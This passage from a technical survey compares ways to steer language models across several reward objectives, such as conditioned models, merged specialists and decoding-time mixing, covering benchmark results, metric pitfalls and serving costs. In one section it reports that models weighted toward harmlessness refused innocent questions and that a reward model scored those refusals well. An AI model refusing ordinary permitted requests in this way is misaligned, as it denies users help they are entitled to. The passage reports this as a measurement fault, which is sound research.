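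Xie and colleagues describe MO-ODPO as MI-EPO without the second part of the loss, but the original MO-ODPO picks a single winner from each pair, so some of MI-EPO's gain could come from comparing the objectives separately. The comparison also includes no models trained for each weighting, so it shows that better training improves a conditioned model but not how close that model comes to the best possible front.

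### Is the shortfall due to capacity or training?

A conditioned model can fall short of a model trained for one weighting because no setting of its parameters works well for every weighting, or because training hasn't found such a setting. For models of about seven billion parameters with two or three objectives, the evidence suggests the cause is mostly training.

The strongest evidence is Lee and colleagues' comparison of fixed distributions. With the same network, adapter and rewards, the choice of α determined whether the front on humour and helpfulness collapsed or spread out. A model without enough capacity couldn't have spread out under any of the distributions. In the CLP experiments, more training also made the prompted model more steerable.

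The KL penalty is another cause that has little to do with capacity. If a conditioned model only partly follows the weighting, each reward counts for less against the penalty than it would for a specialist. When Lee and colleagues divided the penalty by the number of objectives, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 for two objectives and 0.067 for three, MAESTRO's fronts improved. They also relaxed a separate limit on how far the model could move from the reference model, so the smaller penalty may not account for the whole gain.

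Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO with a LoRA adapter on Llama-2 7B, but its front stayed collapsed even after four passes through the data. They suspect that the method depends on how steerable the starting model already is. MO-ODPO trains only on which of two responses wins, and a response that is better on both objectives wins under every weighting, so the model learns nothing from such a pair about following the weighting. The adapter's limited capacity is an unlikely explanation, because Xie and colleagues used an adapter of the same rank on Alpaca-7B and got a better front from MO-ODPO than from merged specialists.

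Capacity matters in smaller or more restricted models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, prompting failed only on the smallest T5, but CLP's final-layer version collapsed to a small region even on the three-billion-parameter T5.

A cleaner test would enlarge the adapter and lengthen the training separately, then compare each version with per-weighting models trained until they stop improving. Undertrained per-weighting models make the gap look smaller than it is. The question is also more open with many objectives. Panacea's tests with five and ten styles compared it with merged specialists, not with per-weighting models, and a conditioned model with ten objectives has a far larger range of weightings to learn.

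## Which approach covers the Pareto front better in direct comparisons?

Conditioned models have usually beaten merged specialists when the conditioned model's own developers ran the comparison, but merged specialists often did better when other researchers rebuilt the same conditioned models as baselines. Fewer studies include decoding-time mixing, and their results conflict. Karouzos and Aletras ran the widest comparison so far in 2026, testing their conditioned model, LambdaMix.

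### One adapter per objective, trained together

LambdaMix freezes the starting model and adds one LoRA adapter for each objective. With two objectives, each adapted matrix is

W(w) = W₀ + (α/r)(w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂).

At a weighting of (0.8, 0.2), the model uses the first adapter at 80% strength and the second at 20%. Two separately trained specialists could be merged with the same formula, but LambdaMix trains the adapters while they are mixed. CLP does the same with copies of whole layers.

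Each training step uses one weighting throughout:

1. Mix the adapters according to the weighting and generate eight responses to each of eight prompts.
2. Score every response on both objectives. For each objective, subtract the average score of the eight responses to the same prompt and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Add up the standardised scores according to the same weighting.
4. Update both adapters to make responses with above-average totals more probable, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

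Suppose a response scores one standard deviation above its group on helpfulness and half a standard deviation below on harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, its total is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the update makes it more likely. With the weights swapped, the total is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the update makes it less likely.

LambdaMix trains on only four weightings in rotation: each objective alone, an equal split, and one random draw. All four start at (0.5, 0.5) and spread out during training. After about 30 of the 500 updates, the two single-objective weightings put more than 97% on their own objective. If the random draw is (0.7, 0.3), its weighting would reach those values at update 150 and drift to about (0.94, 0.06) by the end. Roughly half of the training therefore resembles training two specialists, interleaved with training on compromises.

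### LambdaMix against the other approaches

Karouzos and Aletras ran LambdaMix on four starting models: Olmo 3 7B and three Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The baselines include:

- four conditioned models, namely a prompted model, Panacea, Multi-Objective Control and PRISM;
- several ways of merging specialists;
- HoE, which routes between adapters;
- ten per-weighting models, five trained on standardised rewards and five on raw ones.

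The table shows results for helpfulness and harmlessness on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Span is again the gap between a method's highest and lowest average scores.

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Prompted model | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| HoE | 0.760 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Merged specialists | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
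| Per-weighting models, standardised rewards | 0.741 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Per-weighting models, raw rewards | 0.740 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Multi-Objective Control | 0.710 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| PRISM | 0.696 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Starting model | 0.685 | 0 | 0 |

At equal weighting, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, beating all ten per-weighting models on both objectives. The equal-weighting model trained on standardised rewards scored 5.04 and 7.75. As in the MAESTRO comparison, the per-weighting models probably scored below what they could have reached.

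The other tasks were maths problems with instructions about format and, for the two largest models, rewriting a forum comment. The rewrite had to keep the comment's wording while removing clues about the writer's age, job or other attributes. The next table gives hypervolumes for all ten combinations of task and model.

| Task and model | LambdaMix | Best other conditioned model | Merged specialists | HoE | Best per-weighting set |
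|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.624 | 0.784 | 0.471 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen3 4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen3.6 27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.748 | 0.766 | 0.752 |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.404 | 0.414 | 0.558 | 0.450 |
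| Maths, Qwen3 4B | 0.656 | 0.542 | 0.593 | 0.581 | 0.593 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Maths, Qwen3.6 27B | 0.890 | 0.606 | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.386 | 0.395 | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.426 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6 27B | 0.446 | 0.383 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.441 |

LambdaMix has the highest hypervolume in seven of the ten rows. Without reward standardisation, it also leads on the smaller rewriting model, with 0.438 against 0.429 for HoE. That lead means little, because the test has only 111 comments and a single comment changes the privacy score by 0.009. The maths results are stronger evidence, because a program checks the answers and the format, and LambdaMix's lead on the Qwen models is large.

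HoE won both comparisons on Olmo 3 7B, where its helpfulness span was 6.1, against 3.7 for LambdaMix. It may have started from unusually good specialists there. I suspect this because the Olmo results for helpfulness and harmlessness are inconsistent. The merged specialists should have the same endpoints as the per-weighting models trained on standardised rewards. But the merged models' helpfulness rose steadily by 2.95 from one end to the other, while the per-weighting models' span, which includes both ends, was only 0.53. The two sets of results therefore can't come from the same adapters. HoE starts from the same kind of specialists as merging, so if those specialists had more training than the per-weighting models, HoE would have benefited too.

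Among the baselines, merged specialists usually had a higher hypervolume than the conditioned models. They beat the prompted model in seven of the ten rows, Panacea and PRISM in nine, and Multi-Objective Control in all ten. On Qwen3.5, Panacea, PRISM and Multi-Objective Control barely improved on the starting model.

Part of the reason may be that they had too little training. Every method used 500 updates at a learning rate of one millionth. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per update, so no adapter parameter could move by much more than 0.0005. LambdaMix can still learn because its A matrices start with entries of up to 0.35, which amplify small changes in B. In the Panacea baseline, the matching entries start about ten times smaller and the singular values start at zero, so the same updates have much less effect. A higher learning rate might have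 closed some of the gap.

### Hypervolume can look good when steering fails

Karouzos and Aletras retrained LambdaMix on Qwen3.5 with the adapter mixture, the reward weighting, or both fixed at (0.5, 0.5) to find out which part mattered. They then tested each version at the usual eleven mixtures.

| Version | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vary together (LambdaMix) | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
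| Only the mixture varies | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the reward weighting varies | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Both fixed | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

With both fixed, the model was not trained to respond to a weighting, and users could hardly change its behaviour. But its hypervolume of 0.820 was higher than that of any competing method in the first table, including every method designed for steering. About 45% of LambdaMix's lead over the prompted model therefore came from something other than following the weighting, such as its larger adapter or the adapter's initialisation.

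So little steering can produce such a high hypervolume because of how the scores are scaled. Karouzos and Aletras rescaled the helpfulness and harmlessness scores so that −9 became 0 and 9 became 1, then measured hypervolume from (0, 0). At equal weighting, LambdaMix's rescaled scores are 0.81 and 0.97, so this one setting covers 0.81 × 0.97 = 0.79, about 90% of the method's total. With a reference point so far below the results, hypervolume depends much more on the overall quality of the responses than on the range of trade-offs.

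Moving the reference point closer to the scores can change the ranking of two methods. Suppose method A always scores (7, 7), while method B can score (9, 3), (6, 6) or (3, 9). Measured from (0, 0), B has the larger hypervolume, 54 to 49. MAESTRO (Lee et al.) instead sets the reference point below the lowest score of any method on each objective, by 10% of the range. That puts it at (2.4, 2.4), and A wins by 21.2 to 16.6. Adding a poor third method that scores (1, 1) moves the reference point to (0.2, 0.2), and B wins again, by 50.4 to 46.2, so the order of A and B depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

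Averaging the weighted score over all the weightings can also mislead, because it can hide bad results at some of them. In Lee and colleagues' summary test, Panacea had the highest average of the five methods, 0.67 against 0.60 for MAESTRO, but the lowest hypervolume. It did very well at some weightings and badly at others.

Karmakar and colleagues report a similar conflict in their tests of Swiss-Knife, a method that picks each step of a response by comparing candidates. They summarised each method by the harmonic mean of its quality, safety and honesty, which is low if any of the three is low. The untuned model beat merged specialists on this measure, 0.750 to 0.708, but the merged specialists narrowly led on hypervolume, 0.506 to 0.495. With all the weight on harmlessness, the merged model's safety rose to 0.998 but its quality fell to 0.408. Such an extreme setting adds to hypervolume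 because it extends coverage, but it lowers the harmonic mean.

Evenly spaced results can also be misleading. Swiss-Knife had the most evenly spaced front of the six methods, but its harmonic mean varied by only 0.028 across the weightings, less than the 0.030 for the untuned model, which ignores the weighting. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method's even spacing partly reflects a narrow front.

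### Results across studies

The table lists the main direct comparisons. "Merging" means merged specialists and "mixing" means MOD, the standard form of decoding-time mixing.

| Study | Models | Objectives | Approaches compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues (2023) | LLaMA-7B | Two qualities of summaries | Merging, per-weighting models | About level |
| Jang and colleagues (2023) | Tulu-7B | Three pairs of opposite styles | Merging, prompted model | GPT-4 preferred merging, people the prompted model |
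| Yang and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2 7B | Dialogue and summary qualities | Rewards-in-Context, merging, per-weighting models | Rewards-in-Context |
| Wang and colleagues, CLP (2024) | T5, up to 3B | Summary qualities | CLP, prompted model, merging | CLP |
| Zhong and colleagues (2024) | Three generations of Llama | Two to ten, including styles | Panacea, merging | Panacea |
| Shi and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2 7B | Dialogue and summary qualities | Mixing, merging, per-weighting models | Mixing beat merging; mixed results against per-weighting models |
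| Gupta and colleagues (2025) | PaLM 2, two sizes | Dialogue and summary qualities | MO-ODPO, Rewards-in-Context, merging, per-weighting models | MO-ODPO, level with per-weighting models |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | Alpaca-7B and 65B | Helpfulness, harmlessness | PARM, GenARM, mixing, merging | PARM |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | Llama-2 7B | Seven pairs | HoE, Rewards-in-Context, mixing, merging | HoE, though Rewards-in-Context won two pairs |
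| *One Model for All* (2026) | Llama-2 7B | Helpfulness with humour or harmlessness | Multi-Objective Control, Rewards-in-Context, merging, per-weighting models | Multi-Objective Control |
| Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) | Alpaca-7B | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Merging neighbouring models, using the nearest model, per-weighting models | Neither shortcut reliably matched per-weighting models |
| Karmakar and colleagues (2026) | Qwen2.5-7B | Helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | Swiss-Knife, merging, mixing | Swiss-Knife; mixing came last |
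| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Llama-2 7B | Two dialogue pairs, one summary pair | MAESTRO, Panacea, Rewards-in-Context, merging, Bone Soups, per-weighting models | MAESTRO, level with Bone Soups on summaries |
| Karouzos and Aletras (2026) | Four models, 4B to 27B | Three pairs | LambdaMix, four conditioned models, merging, HoE, per-weighting models | LambdaMix in seven of ten tests |

Tsoi and Dönmez are the only researchers in the table who did not test a method of their own. In eleven of the other thirteen studies, the developers' own method did better than the rival approaches. Tsoi and Dönmez's study is therefore a useful check on merging, but it includes no conditioned model and no mixing, so it can't show which of the three approaches is best.

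### Why the rankings disagree

Several methods that won in their developers' tests lost when other researchers tested them. Panacea had a higher hypervolume than merged specialists in every row of its own paper's results, but a lower one on all three pairs of objectives in Lee and colleagues' tests. Multi-Objective Control beat merging by about 15% on harmlessness and helpfulness in *One Model for All*, but lost to it in all ten of Karouzos and Aletras's tests. Liang and colleagues found that PRISM beat three methods that train for one fixed balance between objectives, but it was among the weakest baselines in the LambdaMix study.

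This can happen without cheating, because developers know how to tune their own method and often have to rebuild the others for a different training setup. Karouzos and Aletras, for example, moved Multi-Objective Control to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and halved the allowed gap between the rewards and their targets.

Lee and colleagues took more care than most. For Panacea and MO-ODPO, they tried three learning rates and chose between them on separate validation prompts, but still couldn't get a spread-out front from MO-ODPO and left it out of their main comparison. One setting also mattered a lot for Bone Soups. The original paper suggested giving the main objective a 0.6 share of each ingredient's training reward, but the front collapsed at that value in Lee and colleagues' tests, so they used 0.7. They also dropped the method's final step, because the released code chooses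 the size of that step on data that overlaps with the training set.

The prompted model in the LambdaMix study received only each objective's label, such as "pku_helpfulness", and its weight. Describing the objectives in words helped MAESTRO, so a more descriptive prompt might have narrowed LambdaMix's lead.

Merging has few settings to get wrong, which may explain why it does fairly well as a baseline in other people's experiments. A conditioned model has to learn what the weighting means, and this can fail for many reasons. Given the disagreements, I think conditioned models can reach better coverage, but merged specialists are easier to get working.

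### Testing with reward models that training never used

Most of these studies score responses with the reward models used in training, which can overstate a method's quality. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring their helpfulness and harmlessness responses with two reward models that no method had trained on.

MAESTRO still had the best front on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context had scored respectably with the original reward models, but its front now fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. It learns to reproduce responses that earned particular scores from particular reward models, so it probably depends on those models more than the other methods do. This weakens the evidence from its earlier wins over merged specialists, which were measured with the same kind of score.

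The new scores also revealed a fault in one of the original reward models. On HH-RLHF, a widely used set of assistant conversations, models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals but the new one penalised them, so every method's front got worse at the harmless end. Lee and colleagues therefore trust the result on their other dataset, BeaverTails, more, because its prompts are harmful and refusing is often correct.

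Length and repetition can distort scores too. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, and some of these models wrote responses averaging about 970 words. More than 95% of the responses repeated at least one four-word sequence. When they generated the responses again with a limit on repetition, the average length roughly halved and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The same change hardly affected scores on a dataset rated by people. Differences in how two methods generate text can therefore change which one scores higher, even if their training is equally good.

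### Where mixing stands

Mixing is the hardest approach to rank. It beat merging in the tests by Shi and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, but lost badly to it in Karmakar and colleagues' tests. *MATO* (2026) introduces a method for steering a model during generation without training it, and compares this method with trained and untrained alternatives on helpfulness and humour. Per-weighting models, Rewards-in-Context and MOD all gave smooth, well-spread fronts, while stating the weighting to an untrained model steered it poorly. The three trained methods were all baselines, so there was no incentive to favour one of them, but smooth fronts don't show which gave the best responses.

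LambdaMix and MAESTRO, the two strongest recent conditioned models, have not been compared with each other, or with MOD in any published test by their developers. Their gains over merged specialists can't be compared directly either, because the two studies used different starting models, reward models and reference points. On helpfulness and harmlessness, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 20% above that of merged specialists, and LambdaMix's was 18% above on Qwen3.5. LambdaMix has only been tested with two objectives at a time, while MAESTRO's tests include three.

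## What does each approach cost to train, store, serve and extend?

Costs are easier to compare than Pareto fronts because most of them can be worked out by counting. Suppose a developer has M objectives and wants to offer N weightings of them. In the table, a "pass" means running the text so far through a network once to get its scores for the next token.

| Approach | Training runs | What the developer stores | Passes per token |
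|---|---|---|---|
| Per-weighting models | N | N models | 1 |
| Merged specialists | M | M specialists | 1 |
| Decoding-time mixing | M | M specialists | M |
| Conditioned model, weighting in the prompt | 1 | 1 model | 1 |
| Conditioned model, weighting in the parameters | 1 | 1 model plus a part for each objective | 1 |

The number of weightings, N, is usually much larger than the number of objectives, M. For three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1, for example, the choice is between 66 models (one per weighting), three specialists (one per objective) and one conditioned model.

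### Training

The training times Lee and colleagues report for harmlessness and helpfulness fit this rule closely. Their eleven runs, one per reward weighting, took 101.94 GPU-hours and their two specialists took 18.53, or 9.27 GPU-hours per run in both cases. Their conditioned model, MAESTRO, took 8.95 GPU-hours for its single run.

The rule counts runs, which differ in length. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea also produce a single model, but they took 20.12 and 20.37 GPU-hours, more than the two specialists together, because they need additional training stages or more passes through the data. A conditioned model therefore saves compute only if it learns to follow the weighting in less training than M specialists need together. With two objectives, that saving is easy to lose. In the CLP experiments, the prompted T5 model took about 60,000 steps to become steerable, as many as six specialists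 trained for 10,000 steps each.

GPU-hours also don't measure how long a developer has to wait. Specialists can be trained independently, so a developer with enough machines can train them all at the same time and have them ready after about nine hours. Merging methods that tune their ingredients are less simple to train. Lee and colleagues list Bone Soups at 18.78 GPU-hours "or more" because its search for a good mixing share takes extra compute. The search that Xie and colleagues recommend, three trials at 20% of full training, would add up to 11 GPU-hours in this setting.

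For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and two objectives, Karouzos and Aletras counted the responses each method generates in training and the adapter parameters it stores.

| Method | Runs | Responses generated | Adapter parameters stored | Weightings available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Prompted model | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | any |
| Merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | any |
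| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | any |
| Per-weighting models | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

Every run generates 32,000 responses. HoE's third run trains its router. LambdaMix needs one run but takes as much storage as two merged specialists, because it has one adapter per objective.

The differences in storage are too small to matter here. Even the five per-weighting adapters add only 0.4% to the frozen model's nine billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 66 MB, compared with 18 GB for the model itself. Storage matters more when developers fine-tune all the parameters, because five complete copies of the model would take 90 GB.

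None of the approaches reduces the work of testing much. Because users can turn harmlessness down, Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful responses before deployment and restrict them where necessary. Their evaluation on helpfulness and harmlessness used 1,354 prompts at eleven settings, or about 14,900 responses, nearly half as many as LambdaMix needed for training. Five per-weighting models have only five settings to test, while a model that accepts any weighting has infinitely many, so its developer can only test a sample.

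### Generating a response

With mixing, every specialist has to process the prompt and every token of the response. The smallest case involves two models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mixed a tuned model with its reference model to change the strength of the KL penalty after training. If β was the penalty in training, then choosing each token according to the scores

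λ × (tuned model's scores) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's scores)

approximates a model with a penalty of β/λ. This follows from the same formula as MOD, with the reference model in place of a second specialist. At λ = 0 only the reference model counts, at λ = 1 only the tuned one, and larger values go beyond the tuned model. When Liu and colleagues asked how to make a fake credit card, the mixture gave instructions at λ = 0 and a firm warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its sentences had started to fall apart.

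Running two models doubles the generation time and the memory. Wang and colleagues, who developed CLP, generated responses to 1,000 prompts with CLP and with two models, and found that CLP was about twice as fast.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the cost. One is to average the parameters of the two models, which worked in their tests but gave worse results than mixing. The other is to use mixing only to search for a good penalty. A developer tries many values of λ without any training, picks the best, and then trains one ordinary model with that penalty. The search is a good guide because, in their experiments, the mixture behaved very much like a model trained from scratch with the same penalty. The same approach could work for reward weightings. A developer who needs only one or two could find them with MOD and then train a model for each, although MOD has matched such models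 less consistently.

Mixing takes more memory and computation with each added objective. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that MOD uses more memory than other methods, and suggest using adapters on a shared model or spreading the specialists over several machines. Three full copies of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 take 48 GB, while one copy with three rank-64 adapters takes less than 17 GB. Adapters don't reduce the number of forward passes, though, because each one changes the calculations throughout the network. Spreading the specialists over several machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

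Steering a large frozen model with small reward models is a form of mixing that takes less computation than running several large specialists. If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, two 7B reward models add about 22% to the computation of running a 65B model, and a single conditioned 7B reward model, as in PARM, adds about 11%. A second 65B specialist would add 100%.

Merged specialists and CLP average the parameters once for each weighting and then run as one ordinary model. Averaging two specialists takes about two multiplications per parameter, and generating one token takes about one, so the averaging takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating a couple of tokens.

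Adapters make this even easier. A server can add a finished adapter to the frozen matrices before it starts to generate, so a single LoRA-adapted model is no slower than the original, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Karouzos and Aletras note that LambdaMix can be merged the same way once the user has fixed a weighting. Panacea can be too, because multiplying each singular value into one of its two vectors turns Panacea's adapter into an ordinary LoRA adapter.

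Writing the weighting into the prompt doesn't change the network, but it makes the prompt longer. MAESTRO's instructions for two objectives, including a description of each, take fewer than 60 words. Wang and colleagues point out that the extra text uses up some of the model's context window. That matters little for a model that can read thousands of words.

### Many users with different weightings

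Most services have many simultaneous users, and a GPU is efficient only if it processes many requests together. According to *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a GPU needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to be fully used during token generation. The approaches differ most in how easily requests can share a batch, which is easy if they all use the same matrices.

A prompted model uses the same parameters at every weighting, so an ordinary server can batch requests from a user who wants (0.9, 0.1) and another who wants (0.2, 0.8).

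Merging full copies is much less convenient, because every weighting produces a different set of matrices. Each averaged version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 16 GB, so 100 GB of memory has room for only six weightings. Requests with a seventh have to wait, or the server has to average the parameters again and run those requests separately. CLP's speed advantage over mixing therefore depends on having enough requests with the same weighting. This is no problem for a company that sets one weighting for its whole product, but it could be a serious one for a chatbot that lets each user choose a weighting with a slider.

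With adapters, requests can share most of the computation. The server runs the frozen model on the whole batch, then computes each request's adapter output separately and adds it. The number of adapters that fit in memory depends heavily on the model. The figures from Chen and colleagues are for rank-64 adapters.

| Model | Size of one adapter | Adapters that fit in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.21 GB | 474 |
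| Qwen3 32B | 0.70 GB | 142 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.58 GB | 63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 6.18 GB | 16 |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of each layer into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. An adapter for such a model has separate matrices for each expert, so it can be much larger than an adapter for an ordinary model of similar size.

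If a server prepared one merged adapter of this size for each weighting, three objectives weighted in steps of 0.1 would require 66 adapters. These would fit in 100 GB for the first three models but not for the mixture-of-experts models. Four objectives would require 286 adapters, which would fit only for the smallest Llama.

Requests can wait a long time when too few adapters fit in memory. Chen and colleagues tested S-LoRA, a system for serving many adapters, with 256 adapters for Mixtral on four pairs of GPUs, varying the share of adapters that fit in memory from 10% to 50%. When the share was low, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token; the target was a quarter of a second. These requests had to wait for others to finish and free up memory, while the GPUs ran small batches and had computing power to spare. Chen and colleagues' own system, InfiniLoRA,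 moves the adapters to a separate server and overlaps its work with that of the main model. It handled about three times as many requests within the same time limits.

*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes how adapters of different ranks slow each other down when they share a system. A developer who trains all the specialists can avoid this by giving them the same rank.

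Users with different weightings don't actually need separate adapters, however. Leaving out the scaling constant, the adapter part of a layer with input x is

(w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂)x = w₁B₁(A₁x) + w₂B₂(A₂x).

The server can therefore keep one adapter per objective, apply all of them to every request, and multiply each result by the user's weight for that objective. With two objectives, two adapters cover every weighting, but each layer needs two small calculations instead of one. This works for LambdaMix and for specialists whose adapters the developer merges after multiplying out each pair of matrices. Panacea is even simpler because requests differ only in the few numbers that scale its vectors. The developer may have to modify the server, though, because the systems Chen and colleagues describe apply a single adapter to each request.

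Mixing also allows different weightings in one batch, because the weighting affects only the final scores. But each request appears in the batch once for every specialist, so with three specialists, a GPU that could handle 90 users has room for only 30.

### What each approach requires

Mixing places the fewest requirements on the models, which only need to share a vocabulary. It uses only their next-token scores, so the owner of a specialist could in principle keep its parameters private and supply the scores for each token.

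Merging requires access to the specialists' parameters. A developer can merge specialists trained by others, but only if they all come from the same reference model.

Merging and mixing need no reward models once the specialists exist. Training a conditioned model usually requires all of them at once, because every response must be scored on every objective. This added little compute for Lee and colleagues, whose reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness were versions of GPT-2 large, far smaller than the seven-billion-parameter model they were training. Scoring every response on five objectives with reward models as large as the language model would take considerably more compute.

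Some conditioned models also require the range of each reward. Rewards-in-Context uses it to convert weightings into target scores, and MO-ODPO uses it to put the rewards on a common scale. MAESTRO chooses weightings using ranks, so it doesn't need the ranges. When Lee and colleagues used the ranges instead, MAESTRO's fronts barely changed, so using ranks is more convenient but doesn't give better responses.

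### Adding an objective

Specialists seem to have a clear advantage when adding an objective, because the existing ones don't need retraining. When Jang and colleagues added two styles to their six preferences, merging required training only two new specialists, while the prompted model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations.

Jang and colleagues argue that the compute needed to train a prompted model grows exponentially with the number of preferences, while merging needs compute only in proportion to that number. The number of combinations does grow exponentially, but a prompted model doesn't necessarily have to train on all of them. It can learn from a sample, as models trained on random weightings do. Jang and colleagues also limited each training run to one pass through the same 10,000 prompts. Unless the prompted model was trained on every prompt with every combination, retraining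 it probably took less compute than training the two new specialists.

The GPU-hours from Lee and colleagues support this. A new specialist would take about 9.3 GPU-hours, and retraining MAESTRO on three objectives would take about 9 if it needed no more training than before. The main advantage of separate specialists may be easier testing. A user who gives the new objective no weight gets exactly the same merged model as before, but a retrained conditioned model might respond differently to every user, so the developer has to retest it completely.

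Not every merging method keeps this advantage. Bone Soups trains each ingredient on a mixture of all the objectives, so a new objective changes every ingredient. Mixing leaves the old specialists unchanged, but each new one adds a forward pass for every token generated.

Prompted models may be able to take on a new objective without further training if the prompt describes it. Lee and colleagues tried this with MAESTRO. They took a model trained only on harmlessness and helpfulness, replaced harmlessness with humour in the prompt, and measured its front on humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. For comparison, they gave the same prompts to the supervised starting model, before any reinforcement learning, and to a MAESTRO model trained on the pair being tested.

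The transferred models covered most of a front on the pair of objectives they had not trained on. Their scores spread over a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's, which barely responded to the numbers. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow a stated preference rather than just memorising how to trade off one pair. Methods that store a separate adapter or set of vectors for each objective can't do this, because they would have nothing to load for the new one.

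The test was fairly easy, however. Both pairs include helpfulness, so only one of the two objectives was new. The helpfulness reward favours long, detailed responses, while the humour reward favours brief, casual ones. Refusals, which often score well on harmlessness, are also short. A model that had learned to write less as the weight on helpfulness fell would therefore score better on humour without being any funnier. The prompt's description of humour also included the instruction to "keep it brief and casual". A harder test would use two new objectives that don't depend on length, such as factual accuracy and politeness.
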